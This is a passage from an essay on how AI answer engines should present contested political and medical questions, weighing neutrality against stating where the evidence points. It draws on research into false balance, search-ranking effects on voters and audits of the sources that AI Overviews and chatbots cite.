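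OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. The company points out that most of the sampled responses had nothing to do with politics. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one in ten political responses was biased if one response in a thousand were political, or one in a hundred if one response in a hundred were. The figure is reassuring about ChatGPT as a whole but is weak evidence of how it answers political questions.

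*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that the company never defines "bias". OpenAI would answer that the five faults are its working definition. But most of them concern how a model talks to the user, and only the fault of covering one side directly addresses whether an answer leaves out a position. GPT-5 thinking also graded its own responses along with those of other models, so it could miss a slant that it shares. OpenAI wrote sample responses to check the grader against, and even these didn't score a perfect zero under its strict rules.

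For answer engines, the most serious gap is that OpenAI left web search out of the test, because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources. A model with no slant of its own will still write a slanted answer if nine of the ten pages it receives come from one side. Anthropic did test how often Claude searches the web when asked about the American midterm elections. Using more than 600 prompts, it found that Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. These rates don't measure how fairly Claude reports what it finds.

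### What the fasting and meat questions would look like

An answer on fasting that takes no side might read as follows, with a citation for each claim:

> Some diabetes specialists consider fasting a reasonable option for people with type 2 diabetes. They cite trials in which participants lost weight and their blood sugar fell. Others see no reason to prefer it to an ordinary diet with the same calories, and object that many of the trials were short. Both groups warn that skipping meals can be dangerous for people who take insulin.

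For someone who would have opened only one link, this answer is more useful than a list of them. The assistant presents the insulin warning as common ground, so a reader won't mistake it for one group's opinion. But the patient asked whether fasting is beneficial, and the assistant doesn't tell her which group has the better evidence. OpenAI's rule for factual questions would require the assistant to go further.

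The meat question suits the approach better:

> Cattle produce methane, and eating less beef would reduce emissions. People disagree about whether governments should bring this about. Supporters of a meat tax argue that the price of meat should cover the harm done to the climate. Farmers' groups reply that a tax would ruin family farms, some of them on land where only grass will grow. Some economists would tax emissions from every source rather than try to change diets. Others think people should decide for themselves what to eat, and the state should only inform them. By "restricted", do you mean a tax, a ration or smaller portions in schools?

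The engine states the facts about methane without attribution and attributes the arguments about government to the people who make them. It describes four positions, because supporters of a general emissions tax don't belong with either the farmers or the advocates of a meat tax. An environmentalist and a farmer could both read this without feeling misrepresented, and each would learn something about the other's reasons.

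### Choosing the main positions is already a judgement

An engine that takes no side still chooses which positions to include, and that choice affects which ones seem moderate to readers. The answer on meat leaves out people who think killing animals for food is wrong regardless of its effect on the climate. A meat tax is the most drastic of the four positions it includes. If the answer also included a call to close the slaughterhouses, the same tax would look like a compromise, even with the rest of the text unchanged.

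Giving each view space according to how many people accept it still requires judgement, because somebody must decide which people to count. A fair summary of opinion on eating beef would be very different in India and in Argentina. The rule also favours whatever most people already believe. In 1800, an answer that followed it would have given defenders of slavery a generous share of the space. OpenAI deals with such cases by listing slavery among the questions that are no longer open, so the company itself decides where neutrality stops. It concedes that its neutrality principle may be controversial, since the assistant may remain neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

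Defenders of neutrality can admit all this and reply that choosing which positions to include is a smaller judgement than choosing the winner, and easier for outsiders to check. An animal rights group that finds its view missing can point to the philosophers and parties that hold it and ask for a sentence about it. Opponents of a meat tax would have to win the whole argument to overturn a verdict in its favour. A company can also publish its standard for including a view, and ask people from each camp whether they recognise their views in the answers. A list of links is also a selection, and the people it leaves out have no published standard of balance to appeal to.

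I think this reply works for the meat question, where readers have their own values and mostly need to know what others think and why. It is weaker for fasting. Few patients belong to a group that would notice a missing position, and a patient deciding whether to skip breakfast needs to know how good the evidence is, even if the answer describes each side fairly.

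## The case for saying where the evidence points and how strongly

A patient who asks whether fasting is beneficial wants an answer, so on the third view the answer engine should tell her which way the evidence points, how strongly, and what nobody knows yet.

Supporters of this view add that leaving out the weight of the evidence can mislead readers. A reader who sees two positions side by side will reasonably assume they have similar support, because she would expect to be told if they didn't. The psychologist David Rapp gives a medical comparison in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022). If 99 doctors said you needed surgery and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. A report that interviewed one doctor from each side would leave out the 99-to-1 split.

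The fear that a slanted engine could sway millions of people in the same direction also applies to an engine that overstates disagreement. If it tells a billion users that experts disagree about something the experts have settled, it moves all of them towards doubt.

### False balance in the news

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from American newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming that four leading papers ran between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 sampled stories that dealt with its cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists were saying. The rest were split almost evenly between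 stories that stressed doubts about the human contribution and stories that gave only the scientists' view.

Coverage in 1988 and 1989 mostly matched the science. It became balanced from 1990, when a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news, even though scientists were growing more confident. The Boykoffs blame a professional routine rather than accusing reporters of taking the sceptics' side. A journalist with no time or training to check a scientific claim quotes an opponent instead. An answer engine can read far more than a reporter on a deadline, but it may reproduce the routine if it summarises articles written that way.

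The BBC had a similar problem. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review of its science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought the quality was generally high, but found that an "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion", according to Chemistry World's *The BBC Trust's review of the corporation's science reporting*. He called the climate change coverage a "microcosm of false balance", as Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage* recounts. The BBC's standard of due impartiality should have prevented this, since it doesn't require equal time. Three years later Jones complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes, according to Ponsford's *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (2014).

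None of this shows how the coverage affected its audience. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that around 97% of climate scientists who publish on the subject agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public's estimates of that agreement average between 57% and 67%. But lobbyists and politicians also spread doubt directly, so we can't infer from the gap how much of the damage came from balanced reporting, though experiments can isolate its effect.

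### What a pair of quotations does to readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed all participants exactly how many experts held each view. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and he told them how he had picked the comments. The comments should not have affected anyone who used the count properly, so this was a hard test of whether false balance distorts people's perception of expert opinion.

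Koehler began with film reviews, because critics' opinions are easy to count. People estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had praised and five that had divided them. One group saw only the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. In all three versions of the experiment, the group that read excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the divisive ones. The groups differed by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). The difference was largest when Koehler had people rate each excerpt, which ensured that they read it.

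The other experiment is closer to what an answer engine does. Koehler recruited 402 people online and showed each of them one statement that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements and were divided on the other two:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
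| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Everyone saw the percentages for their statement, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side. One question asked how likely two economists picked at random were to share an opinion. The percentages in the table are enough to calculate this. For the carbon tax, the chance is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, and for the minimum wage it is about 35%.

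The comments made people see less agreement where the economists largely agreed, and made little difference where they were divided. People who had read the comments were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. The order of the percentages and comments didn't matter. The effect of the comments was small, though, and didn't show clearly in one of Koehler's three measures of agreement, a prediction of how 20 more economists would vote. He also chose subjects few people feel strongly about, so the results may not apply to climate change or vaccines.

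Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. People read a contrarian's claims that climate change is not a problem, either alone or alongside a climate scientist's view. In both cases they came away thinking that experts agreed less, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. But people who then read a statement about where most experts stood showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the evidence.

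This result and Koehler's, in which readers had the count and were still misled, could both be true because the two researchers made different comparisons. Koehler found that adding a pair of quotations to a count makes readers' impressions less accurate than the count alone, while Imundo found that adding a statement of the consensus to contrarian claims corrects them. The form may also matter, since Koehler gave the consensus as a table of figures and Imundo stated it in words. Koehler cites an earlier study in which figures about the consensus on vaccines worked better with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

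Learning that experts agree doesn't necessarily change readers' minds. Rode et al. (2021) find good support, with some exceptions, that messages about the scientific consensus raise people's estimates of that consensus, but mixed results for belief in global warming and support for action. These mixed results matter less for an answer engine than for a climate campaigner, because the answer engine's task is to inform the reader.

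One remedy is to give the better-supported side more room. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested a version of this in three experiments with 887 people. Participants read about an invented disease and a vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate with either three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, or five advocates and one opponent. The debate made people less willing to be vaccinated, and the researchers found no evidence that the five-to-one panel reduced this harm, even when every guest spoke. A short warning beforehand about how false balance works did reduce it. The participants were mostly students and the format was television, so the result may not hold for written answers. Still, it suggests that an answer engine should explain why it gives one view more space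 than another, rather than rely on readers to notice the difference.

For the 2020 election, the engine would therefore name the winner first and mention the denials only to report who makes them. Quoting a campaign lawyer beside an election official would repeat the false balance that Koehler tested in his experiment.

### Three methods of weighing

Journalists, Wikipedia's editors and medical researchers have each worked out a method for conveying how much support a claim has.

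The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting for reporters who can't judge a scientific dispute themselves. They find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, in practice often by counting experts. They then tell the audience, while still reporting that others disagree, without having to decide what is true themselves. *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* (Dunwoody, 2014) points out that a reporter can describe a claim accurately even when the claim is false. The BBC Trust adopted much the same rule in 2014, when it asked journalists to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lay and make it clear to audiences.

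Wikipedia's due weight policy requires editors to represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. The opinions of the general public and of the editors don't count. This avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's rule, which tells the assistant to consider both public acceptance and evidence. Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss the modern belief that it is flat, although a separate article does. An article about a minority view must make clear that it is one, so readers don't have to infer this from the article's length.

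Due weight depends heavily on which sources count as reliable, and editors argue about this constantly. It is also slow by design, so a researcher who overturns an accepted theory will get little space until other sources take up the result. That delay is reasonable for an encyclopaedia, but when someone asks an answer engine about last week's trial, there may be no settled literature to count.

**GRADE.** Both of these methods mostly ask who believes a claim. Medical researchers needed a way to rate the evidence itself, and many of them now use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Its ratings apply to a particular outcome, such as the effect of fasting on weight, and not to a treatment as a whole. There are four levels:

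- High: the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts with a high rating. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what people do, usually starts with a low one. Reviewers can then raise the rating, for example when the effect is very large, or lower it for any of five reasons.

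| Reason | What it means | How it could arise with fasting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The way researchers ran the trials may have distorted the results | Everyone knows which diet they are on, and many drop out |
| Inconsistency | Trials of the same treatment give different results | Blood sugar falls in one trial and not in the next |
| Indirectness | The trials studied different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question | Participants had no diabetes, or researchers measured only weight |
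| Imprecision | The data are too few to pin down the effect | Sixty people are too few to tell a modest benefit from none |
| Publication bias | Researchers may not have published disappointing results | A company that sells a fasting app sits on a failed trial |

The GRADE method separates the size of an effect from the certainty of the evidence, which everyday language tends to mix up. For example, there can be strong evidence that an effect is weak. Reviewers using GRADE's standard wording write that a treatment "reduces" something when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. An answer engine could adopt this wording now, although most readers would need a line to explain it.

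The ratings still involve judgement, and two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a flaw is serious enough to lower the rating by a level, but they have to give their reasons. Douglas (2012), in *Weighing Complex Evidence in a Democratic Society*, asks for a method of weighing evidence that is complete, rigorous and transparent enough for other experts to criticise. A GRADE table is much more transparent in this sense than a sentence that begins "experts believe".

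### Rating the evidence on fasting

A systematic review gathers all the trials that meet a published set of criteria, rather than whichever come up first in a search. *Intermittent fasting strategies and their effects on body weight and other cardiometabolic risk factors* (Semnani-Azad et al., 2025) combined 99 randomised trials with a total of 6,582 adults and used GRADE to rate the results. Nearly nine in ten participants had an existing health condition.

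People lost more weight by fasting or by ordinary calorie-cutting than by eating as they liked. Only alternate-day fasting led to more weight loss than ordinary calorie-cutting, by an average of 1.29 kg. The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as moderate and noted that it fell short of the 2 kg that would matter to a person with obesity. Trials that lasted 24 weeks or longer showed no advantage for fasting over ordinary calorie-cutting.

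The patient, however, asked about diabetes. The review covers adults in varied health, and the 1.29 kg is a difference in weight, whereas she may care more about her blood sugar. In GRADE's terms the evidence is indirect for her question, so an engine that repeated "moderate certainty" would be claiming too much. Taking off one level would make it low. An answer on these lines might read:

> Fasting may help people with type 2 diabetes, mainly by helping them lose weight, but it is probably not much better than an ordinary diet with the same calories. In a review of 99 trials, people who fasted every other day lost about 1.3 kg more than people who cut calories daily. Longer trials found no advantage. Many participants did not have diabetes, so these results are less certain for you. If you take insulin, fasting can make your blood sugar dangerously low, so it's important to speak to your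 doctor before trying it.

The patient now has an answer and can see how firm each part of it is. How much evidence a claim needs depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. The warning about insulin can rest on weaker evidence than the claim of a benefit, because a needless call to the doctor would do her little harm, while an episode of low blood sugar could kill her.

The engine used the reviewers' rating of 99 trials and checked whether it fitted the question, so it didn't have to rate the trials itself in a few seconds. Where no systematic review exists, the engine should tell the reader so and treat its own reading of a few abstracts as weaker evidence.

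### Splitting the meat question

"Should meat consumption be restricted to reduce global warming?" can't have a GRADE rating, but parts of it can be rated in a similar way. Scientists are certain that methane from cattle warms the planet and confident that eating less beef would reduce emissions, though estimates of how much vary with how farmers raise the cattle and what people eat instead. The effect of a particular tax on meat is less certain. Economists can estimate how much beef people would give up at a given price, but they have few real taxes to study, and a country that taxed its own farmers might import more meat.

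An engine can give a level of confidence for each of these claims, but not for the choice between lower emissions and a farmer's livelihood, which is a question of values. A poll of climate scientists wouldn't settle that choice, because their training gives them no special authority on what society owes farmers.

The Boykoffs' study shows how easily questions of evidence can be confused with questions of value. They examined coverage of what to do about global warming as well as its cause, and found that 78% of the relevant stories gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. They counted this as bias because the scientific community had called for mandatory action. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008), on Inkstain, accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be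 done. The objection seems right. A physicist can show that delay will make the planet warmer, but whether to prevent this by law, and at whose expense, also depends on what people value. A newspaper that reports several answers to that question isn't misrepresenting the science.

The engine can still draw conditional conclusions rather than only list opinions. It could explain that a reader who mainly wants to cut emissions at the lowest cost has reason to prefer a tax on emissions from every source, while one who wants to protect small farms might look at payments for farmers who reduce their herds. The reader chooses the aim, and the evidence helps show whether a measure would achieve it.

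### A verdict that came too early

A system that says where the evidence points may do so too soon. Scientists, journalists and a social media company made this mistake in 2020 and 2021, when they dismissed the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan.

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". In March, five researchers wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". The *Washington Post* called the laboratory theory debunked, then corrected its article in 2021. For several months that year, Facebook removed posts that said people had made the virus.

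The apparent consensus did not last. In May 2021, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable. The CIA judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group found that most of the published evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared information the group had requested. The scientists of 2020 may therefore have been right about where the virus came from, but they were wrong to treat the alternative as refuted.

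Part of the trouble was that "laboratory origin" covered several claims, and many reports in 2020 did not define the term clearly. One claim was that somebody had designed the virus as a weapon, and another was that a natural virus, collected for research, had infected a laboratory worker. The virus's genome provided evidence against deliberate design but much less evidence about an accident with an unmodified virus, which could look the same whether the outbreak began in a laboratory or a market. According to the Government of Canada's *Science Shorts 4*, an unbiased assessment requires a clear definition of the factual claim, so that people know what counts as evidence for it.

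Counting experts would not have helped. A reporter using the weight-of-evidence method in March 2020 would have told readers that virologists were close to unanimous in public. But the 27 signatures on one letter were not independent judgements, and Goldman's calculation shows why the later ones may add almost no evidence. One of the letter's organisers headed a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The letter didn't mention this, and *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in 2021.

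Defenders of the third view reply that it requires a statement of confidence along with the direction of the evidence, and that the public verdicts of 2020 lacked one. They would have wanted an answer more like this:

> Most virologists who have commented think the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to people from animals, as earlier coronaviruses did. Its genome gives reasons to doubt that anyone designed it. Nobody has yet found the animal source or independently examined the records of the Wuhan laboratories, so an accident there remains possible. Confidence in any answer is low, and finding the source or examining the records could change that.

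That answer would have held up well and been easy to revise, because an answer engine writes a new reply each time someone asks, while a newspaper article stays the same unless an editor corrects it. But the engine can still retrieve the confident articles of 2020, and a person who read the first answer won't see the revised one unless she asks again. If the answer includes its date and names the evidence that would change it, she at least knows when to ask again.

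The reply also assumes that the engine can judge how confident it should be. If it calls a hundred claims 80% likely, about eighty should turn out to be true, so one serious error doesn't prove that it is unreliable. But developers can check this only on questions that eventually get a definite answer, and the origin of COVID-19 may never get one. Auditors have found answer engines sounding surer than they should, and a user in March 2020 could not have told a justified "very likely" from an unjustified one. When the evidence is as thin as it was that month, a good answer is nearly the same as one that takes no side, except that it adds a sentence explaining why nobody knows yet.

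## Is a list of links a fairer picture than a written answer?

Researchers have tested parts of the assumption that a list of links gives a fairer picture of a dispute than a written answer does, and some of the strongest evidence counts against it. People who want an assistant to show sources and leave the judgement to the reader make this assumption.

### What the order of the links does to voters

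*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes experiments on whether the order of search results could change how people vote. For each of the first three, the researchers recruited 102 people in San Diego, according to Communications of the ACM, and gave them short biographies of the two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. The participants, who knew little about either candidate, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then chose again. All of them could open the same 30 pages, but the order differed by group. One group saw the pages favouring one candidate first, another saw the pages favouring the other candidate first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

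Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, gives the raw counts from the first experiment. The ranking that favoured one candidate raised her support from 8 votes to 22 in a group of 34. The opposite ranking raised her rival's support only from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson combined the two groups in a measure they called vote manipulation power, which divides the votes gained by the votes that the favoured candidates had at the start:

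(14 + 1) / (8 + 23) = 15/31 = 48%

A net 15 of the 68 people in these groups, or 22%, changed sides. The measure is about twice as large because it divides only by the number of people who already supported the favoured candidate, which makes it sound as if the rankings swayed half the participants.

The two researchers also tested 2,150 voters in India just before a real election. These voters knew the three candidates, and the biased rankings moved only 2% to 4% of them. Zweig traces the paper's headline claim, a shift of "20% or more" among undecided voters, to this experiment. The researchers got that number by excluding people who had moved away from the candidate at the top of the rankings. A figure of 80%, which Epstein has quoted in articles, comes from one of many subgroups they examined. Zweig still thinks the effect is real, and a 3% shift could decide a close election. *Can biased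 search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication by Epstein's group, cites more than a dozen full or partial replications.

These experiments show what a biased ranking could do, though Google denies adjusting its rankings for particular elections or candidates. The participants all had the same 30 pages to read, so the experiments also show that any list can include every side and still mislead people through its order.

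Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) then tested single answers in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. In two experiments, they used the same Australian candidates and placed a box with a blunt answer above the search results. One answer began "Tony Abbott is the better candidate". A third experiment used a mock voice assistant and the candidates from Australia's 2019 election.

| What people saw or heard | Vote manipulation power |
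|---|---|
| Biased results with no box | 44.1% |
| Biased results below a box with the same bias | 48.7% |
| Balanced results below a biased box | 38.6% |
| One biased spoken answer | 43.8% |
| Six spoken answers with the same bias | 65.8% |

Adding a biased box to an already biased list had little further effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a biased box above a balanced list moved nearly as many people as a biased list did. A score of 38.6% means about 19 in every 100 people changed sides. The balanced links below the box didn't prevent this, so ordinary results may not correct a slanted AI Overview.

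Noticing the bias had opposite effects in the two formats. Among people who saw only a biased list, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't (68.8% against 39.5%). Among people who saw a biased box above balanced results, those who noticed moved much less (12.5% against 44.4%). Epstein and colleagues suggest that everyday searches have taught people to trust whatever comes first in a list. With the voice assistant, noticing the bias went with a much smaller shift among people who heard four biased answers, but made no clear difference among those who heard six.

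A slanted answer and a slanted list seem about equally persuasive when people know almost nothing about the subject. The comparison is rough, because the list and the box were tested in separate experiments, and an AI Overview would rarely be as crude as these boxes.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to search online for claims they doubt. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality websites, and panels of professional fact-checkers judged whether each was true.

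In the first experiment, 3,006 people rated articles within two days of publication, and the researchers encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching raised the chance that someone would rate a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Among those who had correctly rated a false article, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about the same size when new participants rated those articles months later, and in a separate experiment on COVID-19 stories.

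In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable news sites, and those who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe the articles than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are search terms with hardly any reliable pages to return. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches for that phrase, 63% returned unreliable sites, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned none. A patient who searches for a phrase from an advertisement for a fasting plan could run into the same problem, because hospitals may never use that phrase.

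There are several reasons for caution. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, so part of the effect may be a general increase in trust. The fact-checkers often disagreed, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a clear majority verdict, the increase in people rating false articles as true was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they reanalysed. And in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, with the average score falling from 2.2 to 1.9.

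Data voids can affect answer engines too. Before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua in December 2025, a search for which of them had won would have returned an AI Overview that named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed he had won. A reader given a list of links might have noticed the account's name. But an engine that rewrites the question into several searches could avoid some voids, for example by also searching for just "famine". Aslett's participants searched before AI Overviews existed, so their results can't show whether this works.

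### How much the sources overlap

The boxing example comes from Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), whose *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* is the most direct comparison of ordinary results with written answers. They sent 11,500 queries to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025, including 5,000 real searches from a public log and 1,000 debate questions. They saved the first page of ordinary results and any AI Overview, which appeared for 51.5% of the real searches. They also put the queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model that could search the web.

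The researchers measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. Suppose an ordinary search about fasting returns pages A to E, and the AI Overview cites pages D to H. The lists share two of eight pages, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. Scores range from 0 for lists with no sources in common to 1 for identical lists.

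| Pair compared | All queries | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Each system returned about nine sources per query, so a similarity of 0.18 means roughly three shared pages, and 0.11 means about two. Two Google products that write answers had fewer sources in common with each other than either had with Google's list of links.

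This low overlap doesn't make the written answers unfair, because there has never been one standard list of links. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 queries, using rank-biased overlap, a similar measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. The two search engines scored 0.14, lower than the 0.23 for Google's list and its AI Overviews. A reader who moved from Google to Bing in 2015 may therefore have changed her sources as much as one who now reads the AI Overview, and few people would have considered that a serious problem.

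AI Overviews and Gemini were both significantly less likely than ordinary results to use government and educational websites, and also less likely to use popular ones. The top ordinary result came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. AI Overviews also relied more on YouTube and other Google pages. A patient asking about fasting is probably worse off with fewer government and university pages. But on the meat question, a less prominent site might belong to a farmers' union or a vegan group whose view the large sites neglect.

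Some of the gaps come from publishers' decisions. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which block the crawler that Google uses to collect material for Gemini. AI Overviews also cited sites that block this crawler less often than ordinary search results did, even though the block doesn't apply to AI Overviews. So an answer to a political question could leave out much of the best reporting, with no notice to the reader.

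The sources in a list of links also change less between searches. When the researchers ran 100 queries twice at the same time, with the same device and location, the two sets of sources had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. AI Overviews were especially sensitive to small edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. After such edits, the rank-biased overlap with the original sources was 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results. The wording of the answers tended to change along with the sources.

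### Opening with a yes or a no

On the debate questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Questions answered this way included whether armies should use robots, whether immigration laws need reform, and whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming.

Opening with "yes" on the meat question takes a side in a dispute about values. Epstein's work on answer boxes suggests that an opening verdict could influence people even if the rest of the page is balanced. The gap between two products from the same company suggests that opening this way isn't inevitable.

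But the count covers only how the answers began. An AI Overview that opens with "yes" may go on to present the other side fairly. Some questions in the set also have an answer that most people would accept. One is whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and refusing outright to answer it could be false neutrality. Grossman and colleagues also didn't count how often the first ordinary result takes a side. If that result is an opinion column headed "Why we must tax meat", the list opens with a verdict too, although the reader can see who wrote it and can see opposing headlines in the same list.

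The study is also limited to Google at a single point in time. The researchers used Gemini through its interface for programmers, so people who use the app may see somewhat different answers. The sources from their automated Google searches matched those from searches in an ordinary browser about as well as two automated runs matched each other.

### Pages that a machine wrote

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) examines how often answer engines cite AI-generated pages. The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 different cited pages, extracted text from 19,154 of them, and ran the text through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram labelled about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity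 and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share may be higher, because in the researchers' own tests Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. It flagged none of the 200 texts written by people. Nearly all the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, and many came from sites that the engines cited only once or twice. Few readers would recognise these sites, so the advice to judge a page by its source doesn't help them much.

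A page written by AI isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist may have used a language model to polish her English. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that answer engines cite a good deal of machine-written text, but they didn't run the 712 questions through an ordinary search engine, so we can't tell from their audit whether a list of links would contain less of it.

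### Why studies of source quality disagree

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems, including an ordinary search engine, in response to 100 questions. A language model graded each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality, the author's accountability and how recently the page had been updated. Google's top five results came seventh, with 79.9 out of 100 overall. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.4 and Perplexity 78.5, so Google's list was about as good as most of the written answers' sources.

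Google's list scored 85.3 on the 20 debate questions. Of the eight models that write answers, only Grok 4.1 Fast (90.4) and GPT-5 (90.2) scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.4. GPT-5 also had the lowest overlap with Google's results of all the systems, so an engine can find good pages even when its results are very different from Google's.

The ranking deserves some caution. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages to calibrate the model that graded the rest, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. One author is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third. For contested questions, a bigger problem is that Jin and colleagues graded each page separately. Five calm, well-sourced pages that all oppose a meat tax would score highly, while a mix of pages from campaigners on both sides would lose points for not being neutral, even though the mix could give a reader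 a better picture of the dispute.

Studies disagree about whether AI Overviews use better sources than the search results below them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews used weaker sources for health questions, relying more on commercial sites such as WebMD and less on academic and government ones. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which covered 55,393 trending searches, found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results.

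| Study | Questions | How the researchers rated sources | AI Overviews' sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | What each member of Congress, or the runner-up, is known for | Credibility categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets | Slightly worse: 11.4% had doubtful ratings, against 10.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | A checklist covering authors, references, dates, funding and two signs of medical reliability | Worse on four of six criteria |
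| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches on 19 kinds of topic | A numerical credibility score for each website | Better |

The studies used very different questions. Trending searches follow the news, and most don't bring up an AI Overview, but 96.4% of the health questions did. An engine could easily choose good sources on a film release and mediocre ones on a child's fever.

The ratings also measure different things. A category can include both a careful newspaper and a partisan one, which hides a shift between them that a numerical score would show. A score for a whole website doesn't distinguish its good pages from its bad ones. A checklist rates individual pages, but it rewards visible signs of care, such as a date and a list of references, which a misleading article can also have. Ratings may also be missing. Media Bias/Fact Check covered only about half the sources in Grossman's political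 queries, which makes a gap of 0.8 percentage points hard to interpret.

The overlap in Agnoli and colleagues' data is close to Grossman's 0.18. Of 31,688 pairs of a question and a page, 6,412 appeared in both the AI Overview citations and the ordinary results, which gives a Jaccard figure of 0.20. They also report that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results, but that percentage is higher because it doesn't count the many other pages the AI Overviews cited.

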